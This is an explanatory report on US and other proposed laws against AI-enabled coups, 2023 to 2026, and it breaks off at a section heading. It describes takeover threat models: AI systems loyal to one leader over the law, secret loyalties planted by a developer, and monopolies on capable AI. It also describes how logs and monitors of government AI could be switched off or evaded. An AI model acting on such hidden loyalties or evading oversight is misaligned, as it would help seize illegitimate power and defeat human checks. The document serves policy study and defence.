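# Proposed laws against AI-enabled coups, 2023 to 2026

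## What an AI-enabled coup is, and how a proposal becomes law

An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure or extension of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many cooperating people, such as the soldiers who occupy a parliament and the officials who carry out decrees. Since 2023, researchers and legislators, many of them in the United States, have proposed laws to prevent such a coup or at least make it harder. Some of these laws would require the government's own AI systems to respect the rule of law. Others would require several people to approve certain military actions, forbid developers from building hidden loyalties into AI models, or require AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to refuse illegal orders.

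### Why coups have needed many people

A coup is a takeover of power by illegal means, usually by the army or another armed force. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* reserves the word self-coup for a leader already in office who illegally paralyzes other state institutions to gather power or keep it longer. Such a leader has a lawful claim to obedience. A president who sends troops into parliament may be their commander-in-chief, so the soldiers have to work out for themselves that they should not follow the order, whereas a general who marches on the presidential palace must persuade his troops to break with their government.

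*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on others. They need many soldiers to wield force, many civil servants to run the government, and a whole workforce to sustain the economy. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup, provided that they could keep other forces from intervening. But in mature democracies, soldiers mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same, so an officer who receives a plotter's order has reason to think that the attempt will fail.

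### South Korea, December 2024

At 22:27 on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, though the country faced neither war nor a comparable emergency. Yoon accused the opposition, which held a majority in the National Assembly, of paralyzing his government. The Assembly can end martial law by a majority vote, so whether it could do so that night depended on how many members could reach the chamber.

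The country's Constitutional Court later established what Yoon had ordered, and Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* gives its findings in English. He had the defense minister send troops to the Assembly and told the army's special forces to break down the door and pull out the people inside. He called the police commissioner six times. The police closed the entrances, and some members had to climb the fence to get in. The defense minister told the Defense Counterintelligence Command, a military security service, to trace the Speaker and party leaders for possible arrest. Other soldiers went to the National Election Commission, where they took the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system without a warrant.

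Several people in the chain of command stalled or objected. The special forces' helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how he refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters landed at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. All seven members of the Counterintelligence Command's legal office objected to a seizure of the election commission's servers. At the army's 1st Corps, the legal director, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, advised that the declaration was unconstitutional, which made an order to set up a joint situation room with the police illegal. The 1st Corps sent no troops, though other corps did.

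The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes an airborne brigade commander who kept the live ammunition himself and told his men to avoid contact with civilians. Soldiers at the election commission passed the time eating instant noodles at a convenience store and left without the servers, according to The Korea Times (2024).

At 01:02, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to lift martial law. Yoon complied about three and a half hours later.

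It is hard to say how much of this the refusals achieved. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their duties passively, and it did not weigh one against the other. Soldiers and police also obeyed many orders. Helicopters landed, soldiers broke windows to get into the building, and the police chief who by Won's account would not help arrest lawmakers had already sent his officers to the Assembly.

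In the best-known refusal, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun told his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly sits. The defense ministry decorated him in September 2025, but in August 2026 a special prosecutor indicted him for taking part in the insurrection. The prosecutor alleges that at about 01:04 Cho was still telling a major to drag everyone out of the Assembly, and that he changed the instruction some 20 minutes later, when the vote was over (Kyunghyang Shinmun, *서강대교 넘지 말라"했던 '무죄' 조성현···종합특검선 "불법계엄 알고도 국회에 병력" 기소*). His lawyers say he took the deployment for an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and held his men back on purpose (Asia Business Daily, *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*). An earlier special prosecutor had examined the same conduct and declined to charge him.

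The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) reports that on February 19, 2026, a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, arguing that declaring martial law is not in itself an insurrection, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. The appeal court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

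Five commanders who had sent troops or organized arrest teams received between nine and 18 years in prison in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The prospect of such a sentence may make the next officer hesitate, but an AI system does not face that prospect.

### How AI could remove the check

Yoon's declaration of martial law violated both South Korea's constitution and its Martial Law Act, and military lawyers objected on those grounds the same night. The law had force because people who knew it also had a part in carrying out the orders. If AI systems took over their jobs, whether the law still had force would depend largely on how developers had built those systems. Software that cleared every flight the martial law command requested would not have delayed the helicopters. Forethought's *Policy ideas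 to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* uses the South Korean case to make this argument, and warns that once AI has replaced enough officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or delay carrying it out. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' work.

The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups identifies three sources of danger. The first is singular loyalty, in which an AI system openly obeys one leader rather than the law or an institution. For example, a president might insist that combat robots put his orders above any legal limit, and later send them to surround the parliament.

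A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately built it to advance the interests of a person or group without its users' knowledge. For example, the head of an AI company might plant a loyalty to himself in a model that the army then buys to fly its drones. The drones would pass every test until he chose to use them.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. For example, the director of a national AI project might keep its best hacking system to himself and use it to seize control of the army's robots.

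These dangers can compound. A chief executive who has replaced his engineers with AI systems that obey only him could order those systems to plant secret loyalties in the next generation of models, and no employee would be able to notice.

It is uncertain how soon any of this could happen, or whether it will. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three dangers depended on AI much more advanced than existed at the time, and the two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies use such systems. Forethought also does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since there will probably be pressure to make the systems used in government follow the law. A system that reliably refused illegal orders might even be a better safeguard than a human officer, who might not have the courage to refuse.

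But somebody has to specify what the system should do when the authorities disagree about what is legal. Ryu judged Yoon's declaration unconstitutional within hours. The Constitutional Court took four months to reach the same conclusion, and the criminal cases have not finished. An AI system in the chain of command would have had to decide that night whether the declaration was constitutional, while the president insisted that he was within his rights.

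### From bill to law in the United States

The US Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 voting members and the Senate with 100. Any member can introduce a bill as its sponsor, and colleagues who support it can add their names as cosponsors. Congress does not have to act on a bill after it is introduced. The bill goes to a committee that specializes in its subject, and the chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides whether the committee will take it up. Most bills never leave committee. If the committee acts, it may hold hearings and amend the text before voting on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

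The House and Senate both pass bills by simple majority, but Senate rules let a minority prolong debate, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. One party rarely holds 60 seats, so a bill usually needs support from senators of both parties. Bipartisan sponsorship (at least one Democrat and one Republican among the sponsors and cosponsors) is therefore a useful early sign of a bill's chances.

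Both chambers must pass identical text. When their versions differ, a conference committee with members from each chamber negotiates a compromise, or the leaders negotiate one informally. A provision that one chamber approved can be dropped at this stage. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime. Each Congress lasts two years. Bills not enacted by the end of that period die, as UCF's *Bills and Resolutions in Congress* explains, and their supporters must start again. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027.

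The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill, offers a way around many of these obstacles. It has passed every year for decades, so members attach smaller measures to it that might never get a vote on their own. Forethought recommends it to reformers for this reason, along with the yearly bill for the intelligence agencies. A measure has the best start if committee leaders write it into the base text, the version they agree on before members offer amendments. Even then, leaders can drop it during the final negotiation between the chambers without a separate public vote.

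An enacted bill is a statute, which binds the president and everyone else until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and the same president or a successor can revoke it. Agency memos and directives are weaker still, because the department that issued one can usually withdraw it. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action) is a directive, and Forethought points out that the department could rescind it at any time.

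A treaty is an agreement between states. The president's signature alone does not bind the United States to a treaty's terms. Two-thirds of the senators present must consent before ratification, and some treaties also need a statute before US courts will apply them. The differences among these legal instruments matter for protection against a self-coup, because the leader whom an executive order or directive is supposed to restrain may be able to cancel it.

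The states pass laws of their own as well. Congress can override them, which lawyers call preemption.

### How far a proposal has come

Six stages separate an idea from a law:

1. Published by researchers: a paper or report sets out the idea, perhaps with draft text, but no legislator has taken it up.
2. Introduced: at least one legislator has put the text before a chamber.
3. Sponsored by both parties: a Democrat and a Republican have both signed on.
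4. Approved in committee: the members responsible for the subject have voted for it.
5. Passed by a chamber: the House or the Senate has adopted it.
6. Enacted: it is law.

The third stage is a political milestone rather than a formal step, and some bills pass without it. A provision can also skip stages by going straight into the NDAA, or move back a stage when negotiators remove it.

Few bills become law. Rogers (2025) counted 19,316 measures introduced in the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, and 274 of them, about 1.4 percent, became law according to Legis1. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) ranks that Congress as the least productive since at least the 1980s. The 119th has been slower still. In its first fourteen and a half months it enacted 79 of the 14,273 measures introduced, TribLive reported, and Daily Caller News Foundation's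 *Congress Passing Legislation At Historically Low Clip* put the total at 97 by the middle of 2026.

Congress enacts many of its laws at the very end of its term. Two weeks before the 118th Congress closed, the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* found only 137 new laws in National Archives data, exactly half the eventual total. The archive may not yet have listed every law the president had signed, but a bill still pending in early December may still become law.

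Because so few bills become law, it is normal for a bill to sit in committee for a year, and the delay is little evidence of what Congress thinks of its contents. A lost vote, a veto or the removal of a clause already in the text is much better evidence of opposition. The count of laws also understates how many proposals are enacted, because the text of a stalled bill sometimes becomes law as part of a larger one.

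Many of the bills that bear on AI-enabled coups had other purposes, such as preventing accidents, protecting privacy or keeping ahead of China. They matter here for what they would do against a coup, which can be more or less than their purposes suggest. For example, a legislator who fears malfunctions might write a human-control requirement, a rule that a person must make or supervise any decision to use force. That rule would also keep someone in place who could refuse an illegal order. But it does not specify how many people must be involved or which ones, so the person at the controls could be the one staging the coup.

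## 2023 to 2024: the first laws on human control of weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09. It was meant to prevent malfunctions and attacks on the wrong targets, not coups. The department revised the directive in January 2023, and over the next two years members of Congress tried to write a similar principle into law for nuclear weapons.

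### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), changed little. A defense official called it "a clarification, not a major change," according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023). Its central rule still requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force.

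A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select its own. The directive permits both. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but nobody has to control it by hand. A commander could assess an area, decide to send the weapon in and leave it to operate alone, according to the same agency's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

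How much judgment is "appropriate" depends on the case. A 2018 US government paper called the word "a flexible term" whose meaning could differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for not removing this ambiguity when it had the chance.

Other rules in the directive are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the machine will perform. The department must test each weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it.

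Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. Two of the officials are the same each time: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering for the development decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the decision on use. The officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and resists tampering, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

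This review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, some non-lethal systems, or certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need."

The directive covers only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objected that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, and leaves law enforcement and border control without any rule. It also excludes cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and any AI system that is not a weapon. The directive would therefore not apply if a plotter used AI to draw up arrest lists, follow legislators with unarmed drones or break into an election commission's servers.

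### Who can change the directive

The department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, and so far Congress has only required it to report changes. In June 2023, Representative Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed an amendment requiring the Pentagon to brief Congress on any change (House Armed Services Committee, *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1*, 2023). The NDAA for fiscal 2024 included a similar requirement that the secretary of defense notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change, describing it and explaining the reasons.

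The next year's act added an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The fiscal 2026 act also requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the senior review, and to give its reasons and the waiver's expected duration (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). These reports and notices help Congress find out about a change, but do not let it block one. Congress could do more by writing the directive's requirements into a statute.

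In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that he gave the department 90 days to make sure AI follows the chain of command. That would help against a rebellious general or a malfunctioning drone, but not against a president, who is at the top of the chain.

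### The nuclear launch bill of 2023

On April 26, 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023 in the House. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed a nearly identical bill in the Senate on May 1.

The bill opens with nine findings, which explain why its sponsors wanted the law and also show how little it would have changed. One quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, which had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Another cites a national commission on AI, which had recommended that the United States publicly affirm its existing policy that only humans can authorize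 the use of nuclear weapons.

The next section gives the "sense of Congress," an opinion without legal force. It states that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control cannot comply with the laws of war.

The binding part is a ban on spending federal money to use an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The government cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has withheld, so such a ban works much like a ban on the activity itself.

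The ban's reach depends on two definitions. The bill takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from the version of Directive 3000.09 in force on the date of enactment, so a later secretary could not have loosened the statute by rewriting the directive. It defines "meaningful human control" as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the "time, location, and manner of use." This standard is much stricter than "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it lists the decisions that must stay with people, though it does not specify which people or how many.

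The ban would also have allowed AI that only gives advice. If an AI warning system misread radar data and reported incoming missiles, and the president ordered a launch because he believed the report, the bill would not have applied. The warning system is not a weapon, and a human would have made the decision.

The House bill drew 25 cosponsors, 20 Democrats and five Republicans, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2023). Markey's Senate version had no Republican cosponsors. Its cosponsors were Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley, both Democrats, and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Both versions went to committee on the day they were introduced and died there when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

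Lieu also tried to attach the idea to larger bills. His June 2023 amendment to the defense bill would have required the secretary of defense to ensure meaningful human control over any nuclear launch, and it repeated the definition from his own bill. In July he submitted a revised version without the definition, which would have made it easier for the Pentagon to claim it already complied. In September he proposed a one-sentence spending ban for the defense appropriations bill, also without a definition.

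### What Congress enacted in 2024

Congress did enact one provision, section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with a sense of Congress that AI could improve early warning, communications and planning, provided that the military takes care not to expose its most important weapons to compromise.

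A statement of policy provides that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." These safeguards include "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons, and the procedures for confirming that an order comes from the command authorities.

Section 1638 is law, but it only states policy. It uses the word "should" and does not give any official a duty, withhold money or set a penalty. It still has some value because a president cannot revoke it and members of Congress can cite it when they question the Pentagon.

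Advocates described the provision in stronger terms than its text does. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* said it directed that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control." The section does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control," and its statement of policy uses "should," not "must." Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, claimed in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps final authorization firmly with humans. The text supports that as a goal but does not create a way to enforce it.

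### Why both parties could support it

The idea probably attracted both parties because it did not restrict anything the military wanted to do. The Pentagon had already promised to keep humans in nuclear decisions, and section 1638 endorsed AI for other nuclear work. Members could therefore vote for the act and still favor more military AI and a larger arsenal. The same act directed the Pentagon to plan for a possible expansion of US nuclear forces, as Liang (2025) reported in *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*.

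The proposals also did not limit the president's authority. Lieu's bill would have stopped a machine from launching a nuclear weapon, but the president could still have ordered a launch without anyone's consent. Section 1638 protects people's role in carrying out "decisions by the President". Members could agree that software should not have power over nuclear weapons even if they disagreed about how much power a president should have.

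This support was limited. Only five House Republicans cosponsored the bill, and no committee voted on it, though few bills get that far. Congress enacted the principle only in a nonbinding form, and a binding ban did not enter a Senate committee's draft of the defense bill until June 2026, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### A president who orders the strike himself

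Suppose a president has lost an election and wants to stop the legislature from confirming the result. He orders a drone strike on the hotel where the opposition's leaders are meeting. A loyal officer finds the building on a screen, selects it and fires.

The drone complies with the directive. It attacks only what an operator has selected, so it is semi-autonomous and did not need the senior review. It hits the hotel at the intended time, and the officer understands the controls and could have called off the attack. Its security features keep out unauthorized parties, but the president and the officer are both authorized. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements," which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, but the president meant to target these people.

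If the drone had selected its own targets, the plot would have been a little harder. The three reviewers would have approved the drone for certain missions and targets, and the directive requires a new review when a modified weapon's intended uses differ substantially from the approved ones. But the deputy secretary, whom the president appoints, could waive the new review by claiming an urgent military need.

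One clause requires anyone who authorizes or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war and the military's rules on when to use force. The president and the officer would be violating that clause and committing murder. But the clause does not give anyone else the power to stop them, and it does not require the drone to check whether an order is legal.

The nuclear provisions do not cover an ordinary drone, but extending them to every weapon would not save the people in the hotel. Humans controlled the target, time, place and manner of the attack, which is all that Lieu's definition requires. The officer's decision to fire was also a "positive human action" in execution of the president's decision, as recommended in section 1638.

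The directive would be more useful against the company head who secretly makes the army's drones loyal to himself. If the drones attacked the government, that would be an unintended engagement. The directive requires testers to look for unexpected behavior and requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit the technology. Testers and auditors would still have to find a loyalty designed to stay hidden until the company head needed it.

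The officer ordered to strike the hotel might refuse, but the president could replace him with someone more willing. The directive sets no minimum number of people per weapon, so one willing operator might be enough to operate a whole fleet.

South Korea's declaration of martial law would have met a human-control requirement, because Yoon made the decision himself and people carried out his orders. The helicopters were delayed because they also needed Colonel Kim's clearance. Control was divided, since Yoon's order was not enough without someone else's cooperation. One person can satisfy a human-control requirement, but divided control needs at least two people who can each withhold consent.

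The directive already divides control over which autonomous weapons the military may build and field by requiring three officials to agree. Those officials have no say in particular strikes once a weapon is in service. Multi-party authorization, which researchers proposed for military AI in 2025, would also require several people to approve the weapon's use.

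## 2023 to 2026: rule-of-law requirements for AI in US civilian agencies

A leader who wants to stay in office illegally can use civilian agencies as well as weapons. Those agencies can audit his opponents' charities, cancel their passports or stop their benefit payments. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups describes a scenario in which a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and instructs it to put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Some officials resign, the courts let the program continue, and AI systems loyal to the president replace the staff.

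US rules for AI in civilian agencies have mostly aimed to prevent errors and discrimination, but some would also hinder that president.

### What the requirement consists of

Under a full rule-of-law requirement, an agency must identify the law that authorizes each use of AI and test the system before relying on it. If the system contributes to a decision against someone, the agency must tell that person, give a reason and offer an appeal to an official who can reverse the decision. The agency must also keep records that a court or Congress can inspect.

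Older law already imposes many of these requirements on decisions made by people. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or illegal, and the Constitution requires notice and some kind of hearing before the government takes away certain benefits. But these protections work only if someone can find out what happened. A woman who does not know that software selected her cannot challenge how it did so, and a judge has little to review if nobody recorded a reason.

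### The 2023 order and the 2024 memo

In Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, 150 days to issue rules on their use of AI. OMB issued them on March 28, 2024, in memorandum M-24-10. The strictest rules covered AI that served as a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. By December 1, 2024, agencies had to assess the risks of each such system and test it in realistic conditions, or stop using it.

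If AI affected people's rights, the agency also had to tell them when AI had contributed to a decision against them. Where practicable, they could appeal to a human or opt out. The memo encouraged agencies to explain these decisions but did not require it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a rule in writing if following it would seriously impede critical operations or increase overall risk.

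The memo did not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes computer systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. It did apply to the Pentagon's ordinary office software. Some of its requirements did not apply to the intelligence agencies at all, and the Defense Department did not have to list its individual uses of AI in the yearly public inventory.

Biden covered national security systems in a separate memorandum in October 2024. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights. Because of the word "solely", an official could still track a protest organizer by finding a second reason to do so. According to ML Strategies, another White House memorandum, issued in June 2026, directs national security agencies to adopt AI rapidly for intelligence and warfighting.

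### The PREPARED for AI Act

On June 11, 2024, Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have put similar rules into statute. The bill went to the committee that Peters chaired.

*Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024), a report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, shows that the committee's members were worried about faulty software, not coups. It describes an addiction-scoring model that wrongly kept patients in severe pain from getting painkillers, and an immigration court's translation tool whose mistakes caused a Pashto-speaking Afghan refugee to lose an asylum claim.

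The committee's version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, applied most of its requirements to "high risk" uses of AI. These included any use in which AI output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil liberties, privacy or access to government services, or that could substantially affect the safety of voting infrastructure.

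Starting 18 months after enactment, an agency could not have used AI for such a purpose until it had tested the system in a real-world setting and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. It would also have had to set rules for human involvement and for "reasonable plain-language notice" of decisions that AI helped to make. The agency's own chief AI officer would have decided what those rules required. The bill did not specify who should receive the notice.

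The bill lacked other parts of a full rule-of-law requirement. Agencies had to identify the purpose, benefits and risks of each use, but not the law that authorized that use. They did not have to give affected people a reason for a decision, and the bill gave those people no right of appeal, although it required agencies to train staff who could correct mistaken decisions.

The bill would have banned agencies outright from using AI to infer people's political opinions, religion or union membership from biometric data, such as their faces or gait, and then acting against them. A president could still have used AI to identify opponents from their social media posts. Using the results to rate people's trustworthiness might have violated a separate ban on social scoring, but that ban covered only scoring that could lead to "discriminatory outcomes."

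Unlike the OMB memo, the bill had no general exemption for defense or intelligence. An agency head could waive the requirements for testing, human involvement and notice in a particular case, including for national security reasons, but could not waive the outright bans. The agency had to send each waiver to two congressional committees within 15 days, with its reasons and a plan to comply. After a year, it had to comply or stop using the system.

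The bill would also have required agencies to publish the number of AI uses they kept out of the public inventory as classified or sensitive, with an unclassified summary of each. The two committees could have requested the full inventory, including a classified annex. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, would have reported every year for five years on whether agencies were classifying their uses of AI appropriately.

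If the president were the one attempting a coup, as in Forethought's scenario, much of the protection from these requirements would have depended on people he appoints. His agency heads would have granted the waivers, and his OMB director would have reviewed them. Congress might still have learned what was going on from the waivers and inventories. The president also could not have revoked a statute, and courts could have enforced it against agencies that ignored it.

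Peters narrowed the bill to focus on high-risk uses before the committee approved it on July 31, 2024, by eight votes to three. Seven Democrats and Kyrsten Sinema, an independent, voted for it. Republicans Rand Paul, James Lankford and Rick Scott voted against it, and four absent Republicans recorded their opposition. The committee's report does not give the opponents' reasons. Tillis, the bill's Republican cosponsor, was not on the committee.

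The bill reached the Senate calendar on December 16, 2024, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *PREPARED for AI Act*. It died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Republicans then took control of the Senate, and Paul became the committee's chair. Neither Peters nor Tillis sought another term in 2026.

### The 2025 replacements

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told OMB to revise its memos. On April 3, OMB replaced them with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. The deadline for agencies to meet the 2024 memo's requirements for protecting people's rights had passed only four months earlier.

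The new memo on use kept much of the old one, despite the change of president. It merged the two categories of risk into one, "high-impact AI," and gave agencies a year to comply. Agencies still had to test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the staff who oversee them. People affected by a decision could still get human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate." But the memo dropped the right to opt out and the separate duty to tell people that AI had contributed to a decision against them. The chance to appeal is much less useful to people who don't know AI was involved. Both 2025 memos also left out national security systems.

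So presidents of both parties have accepted testing and human oversight for civilian AI, while notice to the affected person lasted about a year.

### Truth-seeking and neutral language models

Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set rules for the output of AI models. Agencies may buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if it follows two principles. The first, "truth-seeking," requires the model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality," bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order directed OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. In December 2025, OMB told agencies to write both principles into their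 contracts.

Forethought calls these requirements great and would like Congress to refine them and put them into statute. They could prevent some abuses. For example, a model that falsely told officials a lost election had been stolen would fail the first principle, and a developer who hid a preference for one party in a model would violate the second.

But the order regulates how a model answers, and an honest, nonpartisan model could still help with an illegal task, such as compiling a list of the president's critics. The order also allows partisan judgments that the user can see, so an agency could openly instruct a model to favor the president. His administration decides which answers count as partisan, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma.

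### Forethought's proposals, applied to a tax audit

Four of the policy ideas on Forethought's list would help Congress or the courts find out how agencies use AI. The example of a tax audit shows what each idea would add.

Suppose an AI agent at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses which charities to audit. A White House aide sends it the name of a group that registers voters in opposition districts, and the agent opens an audit. Section 7217 of the tax code makes it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask an IRS officer or employee to audit a particular taxpayer, and anyone at the IRS who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. The agent is neither an officer nor an employee. A court might treat the message as an indirect request to the people who run the agent, but if those people never saw it, nobody would report it.

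Forethought proposes requiring comprehensive logging of government AI use and designating the logs as federal records, which agencies may not destroy without the National Archives' approval. The log would contain the aide's message, the files the agent read, its written reasoning and the order that opened the audit. The IRS would hold the log, so the charity would have to seek it in a lawsuit, or a congressional committee would have to demand it. The AI's supplier might have no copy, since government contracts often forbid suppliers to retain data.

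With automatic flagging, monitoring software would detect that the White House had named a taxpayer and send the relevant part of the log to someone outside the agency, without waiting for a request. Forethought suggests sending alerts to congressional committees or to something like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews government surveillance requests in secret. The Senate Finance Committee would be a natural choice, because its chair can already obtain confidential tax returns, but it might ignore the alert if the president's party controlled it. A judge would be more independent, but would need legal authority to stop the audit.

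The other two proposals concern national security agencies. Suppose the aide got the charity's name from an intelligence agency's AI, which had searched intercepted messages for critics of the president. Forethought would increase GAO's capacity to audit AI in such agencies. The auditors could compare thousands of searches and report to Congress that the system repeatedly singled out the president's critics, a pattern that might not be visible in any single log entry.

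An analyst who noticed the searches could also write to the congressional intelligence committees. Forethought wants to reform whistleblower law so that national security staff can talk to Congress more easily. If AI had replaced the analysts, Congress would have to rely on flags and audits.

Forethought argues that AI is in principle much easier to audit than people, because it "thinks out loud" and leaves records that other AI systems can search. But the reasoning a model writes down does not always reflect what determined its answer. The log of the aide's message and the agent's actions would be better evidence. Even so, an agency head loyal to the president could switch off the logging or adjust the monitoring software to ignore the White House. The proposals would work best if someone outside the agency controlled the software and received an alert whenever the logs stopped.

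The same list includes support for law-following AI, which would refuse the aide's request. A Council of Europe treaty contains some comparable duties, including notice and remedies.

### Bills in the current Congress

The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) summarizes selected bills pending on August 3, 2026. None of the summaries mentions comprehensive logging or automatic flagging for civilian agencies, though some of the bills would do part of what Forethought wants.

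The bill closest to its oversight proposals is S. 4402, sponsored by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. It would require the attorney general and the director of national intelligence to report to congressional and judicial bodies every use of AI with access to "unminimized" foreign intelligence surveillance data, which has not yet been stripped of Americans' private information. Those bodies would learn which systems had access but would not be alerted when someone misused one.

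The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid retaliation against people who report AI security flaws or violations. Its lead sponsors are Republicans, Representative Jay Obernolte of California and Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, and it has Democratic cosponsors. It mainly covers employees of AI companies, so it would give more protection to an engineer who found something wrong with the intelligence agency's model than to the government analyst who used it.

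Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, has proposed the FAIR Act, which would ban federal purchases of language models that do not follow "unbiased AI principles." The bill would write the substance of Trump's July 2025 order into law, as Forethought recommends.

Lieu and Obernolte's American Leadership in AI Act combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, including changes to how agencies govern and buy AI. Its breadth may slow it down, since seven House committees have jurisdiction over it, according to American Action Forum. A narrower bill from Lieu, Beyer and Zachary Nunn, an Iowa Republican, would produce federal standards for AI used by agencies and their contractors.

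A much smaller bill has gone further, passing the House on June 23, 2026. The bill, by Brad Finstad, a Minnesota Republican, and George Latimer, a New York Democrat, would require the Small Business Administration to report every year on its use of AI and to explain how it can keep people involved in decisions that AI informs. Someone planning a coup is unlikely to need this agency, but the vote suggests that members of both parties will accept yearly reporting when the burden is small.

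### Speed, secrecy and cost

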